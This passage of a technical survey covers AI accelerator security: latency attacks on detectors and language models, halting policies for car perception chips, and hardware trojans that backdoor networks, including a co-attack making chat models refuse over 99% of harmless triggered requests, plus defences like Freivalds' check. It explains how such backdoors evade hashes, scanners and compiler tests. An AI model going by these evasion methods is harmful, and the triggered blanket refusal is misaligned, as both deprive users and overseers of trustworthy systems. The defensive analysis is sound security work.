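Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring how much time or energy normal inputs use before deployment, then stopping any request that exceeds a set limit. The limit works without detecting attacks, so an attacker can't get past it by disguising one. But it also stops unusual requests from honest users. If 99% of normal requests stay below the limit and a service handles a million of them a day, 10,000 valid requests fail daily. A road scene has a plausible maximum number of objects, so a limit there does little harm. Choosing a limit for a reasoning model is much harder because nobody knows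 how difficult the next question will be.

The limit also has to apply before the computationally intensive step. Many object detectors propose thousands of boxes and then remove the duplicates. Capping the number of boxes that remain reduces the work of later stages, but not the work of removing duplicates. For a language model, a cap on output tokens limits the work of generating the answer, but an instruction to be brief doesn't, because the model may still produce a long answer.

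An operator can limit contention by giving each customer a fixed share of the KV memory. The share has to apply to the person or company rather than the account, since an attacker can open several accounts. Letting small requests overtake large ones also helps, but Wang and colleagues warn that this can leave users with long documents waiting indefinitely. Giving each customer separate chips, the expensive defence against Rowhammer, also ends the competition for a chip's memory.

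Spare capacity helps because delays grow faster than the load. In the simplest model of a queue,

average response time = processing time / (1 − load)

where the load is the fraction of capacity in use. With a processing time of 10 milliseconds, the response takes 18 milliseconds at 45% load but 100 milliseconds at 90%. An attack that doubles the load on a half-empty service therefore makes it more than five times as slow, and the same attack on a service at 60% would make the queue grow without end. When Wang and colleagues spread a model over eight GPUs, their attack no longer worked because it couldn't fill the memory. They kept the strength of the attack fixed, however, and few operators would buy eight GPUs for a model that fits on one.

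### Halting or continuing in a moving car

In a vehicle, a late answer can be as dangerous as a wrong one. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes SlowPerception, an attack in which projected patterns made a perception system detect many objects that weren't there. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 69 metres, and 97% of the simulated drives ended in a collision. An attacker has no time to calculate a new pattern for each frame when the target is a car, so a practical attack needs one pattern that works on every frame, as *VidDoS* (2026) points out for models that process video.

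Most of the extra work arises after the neural network has finished. A tracker compares each newly detected object with each object it is already following, so 20 new detections and 20 known objects require 400 comparisons. In a test of a related attack, SlowTrack, on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, the number of followed objects rose from about 20 to 1,678, and tracking took 140 milliseconds instead of 3. In another experiment, a detector with a fixed number of outputs kept its speed, but the tracker that processed those outputs still slowed down. With subtle changes to the picture, the whole system took at most 1.47 times as long and met every deadline. In an independent evaluation, four attacks on the removal of duplicate boxes didn't work on other versions of the detector. The danger to a real car therefore depends heavily on its software.

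Protecting integrity can make an outage easier to cause. Random bit flips in the weights often do little damage, but if the chip halts whenever an authentication tag doesn't match, a single flip stops the camera system. A disturbance can also cause an outage without such a check. Islam and colleagues note that a manipulated clock can lead to a wrong prediction or a crash.

Whether a chip that processes a car's camera images should halt after an error depends on how long the error would last and what else can control the car. At 30 frames a second, an error in one frame lasts 33 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 100 km/h travels less than a metre. If the chip took 20 seconds to restart, the car would travel 556 metres without its cameras, so it is better to discard the frame and continue. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, IBM's Telum processor has circuits that keep faulty results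 from reaching memory.

A changed weight is more dangerous, because it could make the network miss cyclists in every frame, and the car would drive on as if the road were clear. Stopping the network is then safer if another system can bring the car to a halt. Without such a system, a driverless car on a motorway may be safer if it keeps using the suspect network while it slows down, checking the output against radar where possible, than if it immediately loses the ability to interpret its camera images.

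Anyone who can trigger a safe stop can abuse it. In an experiment called Semantic-DoS, short phrases that sounded like safety warnings made robots halt in up to 98.3% of attempts. If a car stopped at every failed check, an attacker could use it to block a road.

Shumailov and colleagues cite draft safety standards under which a car that cannot interpret its situation slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver. A safer fallback would be a second, simpler system that can steer to the roadside. The second system adds cost, weight and power consumption, and it only helps if the two systems fail independently. If they share a memory chip, a power supply or the same altered model, one attack can disable both.

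## Malicious circuits added during design or manufacture

The defences against altered weights and forged results all assume that some part of the chip works as its designer intended. Attestation, for example, shows that a chip holds a certified key, but a compromised chip can hold one too. A hardware trojan breaks this assumption because the malicious circuit is already in the chip when the customer first switches it on.

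### Triggers and payloads

Most trojans consist of a trigger circuit that detects a rare event and a payload circuit that then does the harm. Factory tests would probably catch a payload that was always on. Lee and colleagues describe triggers that respond to an unusual data value, a sequence of such values, or many consecutive reads of the same memory address. Payloads can change weights, falsify sums, disturb the clock or reroute data between arithmetic units.

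Suppose a trigger compares four 8-bit pixels with a stored pattern. A random picture has a 1 in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) chance of matching, so a million random test pictures have about a 0.02% chance of activating the trigger. An attacker who knows the pattern and can send the chip a picture needs only one attempt.

Attackers have many opportunities to add a malicious circuit, or trojan. The company that designs an accelerator typically buys ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, uses software to turn the design into a layout, and sends the layout to an outside factory. An employee at any of these firms could add a trojan, and so could someone who intercepts the files between them. The customer receives a sealed package with billions of transistors, so a trojan would be hard to find.

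### A backdoor inside a commercial accelerator

Researchers have proposed trojans against neural networks since 2018, but many of their designs require the attacker to know the network before the factory makes the chip. That is unrealistic for an accelerator that customers load with their own models. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2024), first released in April 2023, removes this requirement with a trojan that the attacker programs after the chip is made.

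Researchers altered the DPU, a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx that customers load onto an FPGA. Xilinx encrypts the design files, but the encryption standard has known weaknesses that could let an attacker decrypt the files, change them and encrypt them again.

The trojan does nothing until the product is in use. The attacker then obtains a device, extracts its network, works out which weights to replace, and loads the new values into the trojan. With a car, this could happen during a routine service or through a software update. The accelerator fetches weights from memory in lines of 16 bytes, and the trojan compares the address of each fetch with a stored list. When an address matches, the trojan replaces the fetched lines with its own before the arithmetic starts, without adding any clock cycles.

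The test network recognised traffic signs. With 30 weights replaced, it read 78.15% of stop signs as "right of way" when a pattern covered 6.25% of the picture. Replacing more weights raised the success rate only to about 83%. The trojan added 0.24% to the accelerator's circuitry. Rounding the weights to 8 bits had already reduced the network's accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, and the backdoor left it at about 94%.

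The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, which would mean a total of about 43,500. That is roughly the size of the network's last layer. The whole network, a version of VGG-16, has many millions of weights, so the true share is far smaller.

A backdoor can work with two very large weight changes, but 8-bit rounding sets its step size from the largest and smallest weights in a layer. One very large weight therefore changes nearly every stored number in that layer, and the trojan would have to replace them all. To keep the number of replacements low, Warnecke and colleagues penalised large changes. Before rounding, seven moderate changes were enough for a 90% success rate with the large pattern, but a pattern covering 1% of the picture needed 617.

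The researchers expect the attack to carry over easily to custom chips such as Google's TPU, which is plausible but untested. They loaded the new weights onto the FPGA by reconfiguring it, which nobody can do to a finished TPU. A custom chip would need a hidden programming interface, which the reported 0.24% figure doesn't include.

### Why the stored model passes inspection

The trojan replaces the weights between the chip's memory connection and its on-chip buffer. The model file and the weights in DRAM are unchanged, so the file's hash and signature are still correct. An authentication tag doesn't help if the trojan replaces the weights after the chip has checked them.

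Scanners for backdoored models would also miss a malicious circuit. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes methods that search a network's weights for statistical traces of a backdoor, but the weights would be clean if the backdoor were in the chip.

An owner can instead run the same rounded model in software and compare its answers with the chip's. Warnecke and colleagues point out that this can reveal discrepancies without identifying the backdoor or its trigger. Comparing raw scores should work better than comparing final labels, because the trojan replaces the weights for every picture, including those without the pattern. This shifts some of the scores but usually leaves the label unchanged.

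### Smaller trojans and corrupted tools

Later designs need less added hardware because part of the attack is built into the model. In *HAMLOCK*, the attacker edits a few neurons so that they respond unusually strongly to a trigger pattern. One small circuit detects this response by checking the sign bit or exponent of the neurons' activations, and another raises the score of the attacker's chosen class. The attack always worked on three sets of test images and added as little as 0.01% more circuitry. The paper calls the trojan undetectable, but its evaluation included no hardware tests.

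*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models. Its circuit makes up to eight comparisons, each between two activations. If every comparison gives the expected result, the circuit overwrites a few values inside the model, which activates a behaviour the attacker has hidden in the weights. With the circuit, two chat models edited in this way refused more than 99% of harmless requests that contained the trigger. Without it, they refused 3% and 9%. The trigger can also be a word the model writes, so checking users' prompts may not help.

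The trojan added four lookup tables (the small blocks that make up an FPGA's logic) to a design with 232,998, and raised power use by 0.07%. The true addition is probably larger, though still tiny, because even one comparison of two 32-bit numbers would normally need more than four tables, and Amgain and colleagues note that such counts vary between runs of the design software. They also measured these figures on an accelerator for a model with only 260,000 parameters, while the two chat models had about 3 and 7 billion.

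The attacker can also corrupt the software that generates the accelerator. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) altered FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an FPGA design. Their trojan counts inferences and, from the fifth one on, adds a large number to the score of one class. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 92.96% to 10.12%, about the same as guessing. FINN's own check did not detect the trojan because it tests a single input and resets the design each time, so the counter never reached five.

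Testing a few hundred inputs without a reset would have exposed this version. But a 32-bit counter, which needs little circuitry, can count to 4.3 billion. In a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, counting that high would delay the attack by four and a half years.

### Losing accuracy slowly

A sudden drop in accuracy to 10% would attract attention, but the six trojans that Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues designed in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* (2026) corrupt weights gradually. The researchers chose which weights to corrupt by calculating how strongly each affects the network's error, much as attackers do when choosing bits to flip. On a small FPGA accelerator running LeNet-5, a simple image classifier, accuracy eventually fell to as little as 15.2%, a loss of up to 83.6 percentage points. The trojans used at most 136 lookup tables, about 0.30%, and less than 0.025 watts.

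IEEE's *Hidden Weaknesses*, a summary of the study, argues that a slow decline is especially hard to detect because the accelerator still seems to work. How hard it is depends on how the operator tests the accelerator. Suppose accuracy starts at 98.8% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. If the operator tests 1,000 new pictures each day, chance typically moves the result by about 0.3 points, which hides the daily loss. After a month the loss is three points, which a comparison with the original accuracy would show clearly.

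A better test reuses the same pictures. Because the weights are fixed, a chip that does integer arithmetic should give exactly the same scores every time, so even one changed score is suspicious. The same ranking of weights can also help designers decide which to protect first.

### What regularity gives each side

Because the weights never change, an attacker can take time to study them and choose a few to replace. The fixed schedule makes those weights easy to find. In the DPU, they arrive from the same addresses in the same order for every picture, so the trojan can locate them without analyzing the network. Because memory access is so regular, the attacker can also use an unusual pattern as a trigger, such as hundreds of consecutive reads of one address, which would almost never happen by accident.

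A defender can predict the chip's behaviour as well as an attacker can. For a given input, an accelerator with a fixed schedule and no malicious circuits should produce known scores, take a known number of cycles and read known addresses, so any deviation is a reason to investigate.

Warnecke and colleagues also suggest rearranging the weights before sending them to the chip, since the attacker relies on their order. If the defender reorders a layer's outputs and rearranges the next layer's weights to match, the final answer stays the same, but the trojan replaces the wrong weights. This should prevent the backdoor from working, but it doesn't reveal that the trojan exists.

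### Tests, trusted chips and spare units

A trojan with a rare trigger can evade functional tests, and evasion is easier if the attacker knows the test data. Lee and colleagues describe trojans designed using the test pictures that a customer supplies, with triggers at the edge of the normal range of values. Testing with pictures the attacker does not expect makes this attack harder but does not fully prevent it.

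Another approach is to measure a chip's power use or radiation and compare it with that of a chip known to be clean. This could work if a factory altered only some of the chips. If the trojan was already in the design, every chip contains it, so there is no clean chip for comparison. Normal differences between chips can also hide a very small circuit. Some researchers have looked for trojans without a clean chip by combining detailed magnetic images with machine learning.

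The most direct way to find malicious circuits is to take a chip apart layer by layer, photograph it under an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. This destroys the chip and requires expensive equipment, and someone has to recognise a few malicious gates in an unfamiliar design. It also provides little information about other chips from the same factory.

A designer can add a spare arithmetic unit that repeats the work of each regular unit in turn. If their results differ, one of them is faulty or malicious. With 256 regular units and one spare, the spare checks each unit only once every 256 turns, so it may miss a short attack. It also wouldn't catch the DPU trojan, because both units would receive the same false weights and produce the same wrong answer. Comparing the outputs of chips from different designers would be safer, but it roughly doubles the hardware.

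### Checking a matrix multiplication

Someone who has the correct weights can check a chip's arithmetic without trusting the chip or repeating all its work. Freivalds published the method in 1977. To check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

Suppose A holds a layer's weights, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B holds two users' inputs as its columns, (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product AB has rows (17, 23) and (39, 53). A trojan changes the 53 to 50. If each entry of r is 0 or 1, r can be any of four vectors.

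| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (17, 39) | (17, 39) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (23, 53) | (23, 50) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (40, 92) | (40, 89) | Caught |

The check catches this error half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains why it never does worse. If C is wrong somewhere, take a column that contains an error and hold all the other entries of r fixed. Switching that column's entry between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so at most one of the two choices can hide the error. The verifier can repeat the check with new random vectors:

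chance of missing a wrong product after k rounds ≤ 1/2ᵏ

A correct product always passes, and twenty rounds reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million. If the verifier instead does the arithmetic modulo a prime p and picks entries from 0 to p − 1, one round misses an error with probability at most 1/p.

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices directly takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one round of the check takes about 50 million. But *Maverick* (2026) notes that the check saves no computation when a matrix multiplies a single vector, as happens when a language model writes one answer at a time.

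When the weights are fixed, the verifier can avoid this by combining them in advance, as in Huang and Abraham's check, but with a random r instead of a plain sum. The verifier keeps both r and the combined weights secret. For r = (2, 5), the combined weights are (2·1 + 5·3, 2·2 + 5·4) = (17, 24). For the input (5, 6), the correct outputs are 17 and 39, and the two totals match: 17·5 + 24·6 = 229 and 2·17 + 5·39 = 229. A trojan that adds 3 to the first output and subtracts 3 from the second would pass Huang and Abraham's check, because the plain sum is unchanged. With the secret weighting, the outputs give 2·20 + 5·36 = 220 instead of 229, which exposes the trojan. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, each check needs 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

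The chip must commit to its result before it has access to r. In the 2 by 2 example, a chip with access to r = (1, 0) could falsify the second column without being detected. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore fixes the result first and ensures that later steps use the same matrix that passed the check. Otherwise, a chip could submit a correct product for checking and continue with a different one. According to the paper, checking the product of small matrices may take more computation than multiplying them on trusted hardware.

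The verifier also needs the weights. In the skin classifier example, the start-up could check the cloud company's chip, but the hospital could not without seeing the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) makes the same point about auditors, and its audit system for language models does not yet include Freivalds' check.

Interactive proofs can check matrix products and also the other steps in a neural network, such as ReLU. In such a proof, the verifier asks random questions that a party with a wrong result is very unlikely to answer correctly. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) designed SafetyNets, which uses these proofs to let a cloud server show a customer that it ran certain kinds of network correctly. Lee and colleagues later applied the idea to trojans in an accelerator called SafeTPU. The proofs require extra computation and circuitry, but unlike the other defences, they reliably catch any trojan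 that changes the answer, whatever its trigger.

### When every answer is correct

A trojan can do serious damage without changing the network's answers. It could leak the key that protects the model's weights, for instance by slightly varying the chip's power use, while every diagnosis from the skin classifier stayed correct. It could also drain a battery by switching useless circuits on and off. Checking a proof of correct arithmetic would reveal neither attack. Lee and colleagues recommend combining functional tests with measurements of power and radiation, but a leak of a few bits an hour might be too faint to measure.

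No hardware trojan has been publicly documented in a deployed inference accelerator. Researchers created all the trojans in these studies themselves. *HAMLOCK* acknowledges the lack of widespread incidents in such chips, and cites backdoors reported in military-grade FPGAs and secure boot modules. However, a hidden way into a chip can be a test function that the maker left in rather than sabotage.

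The lack of known cases is weak evidence that accelerators are free of trojans, because few people could find one. Islam and colleagues report that no standard platform exists for testing the security of AI accelerators, and that existing tools mostly check speed and general correctness. Still, an attacker needs access to a chip's design or factory, and for the DPU trojan also to the finished product. Warnecke and colleagues think this is within reach of states and large corporations. Most other attackers would find it far easier to steal a password or exploit a software bug.
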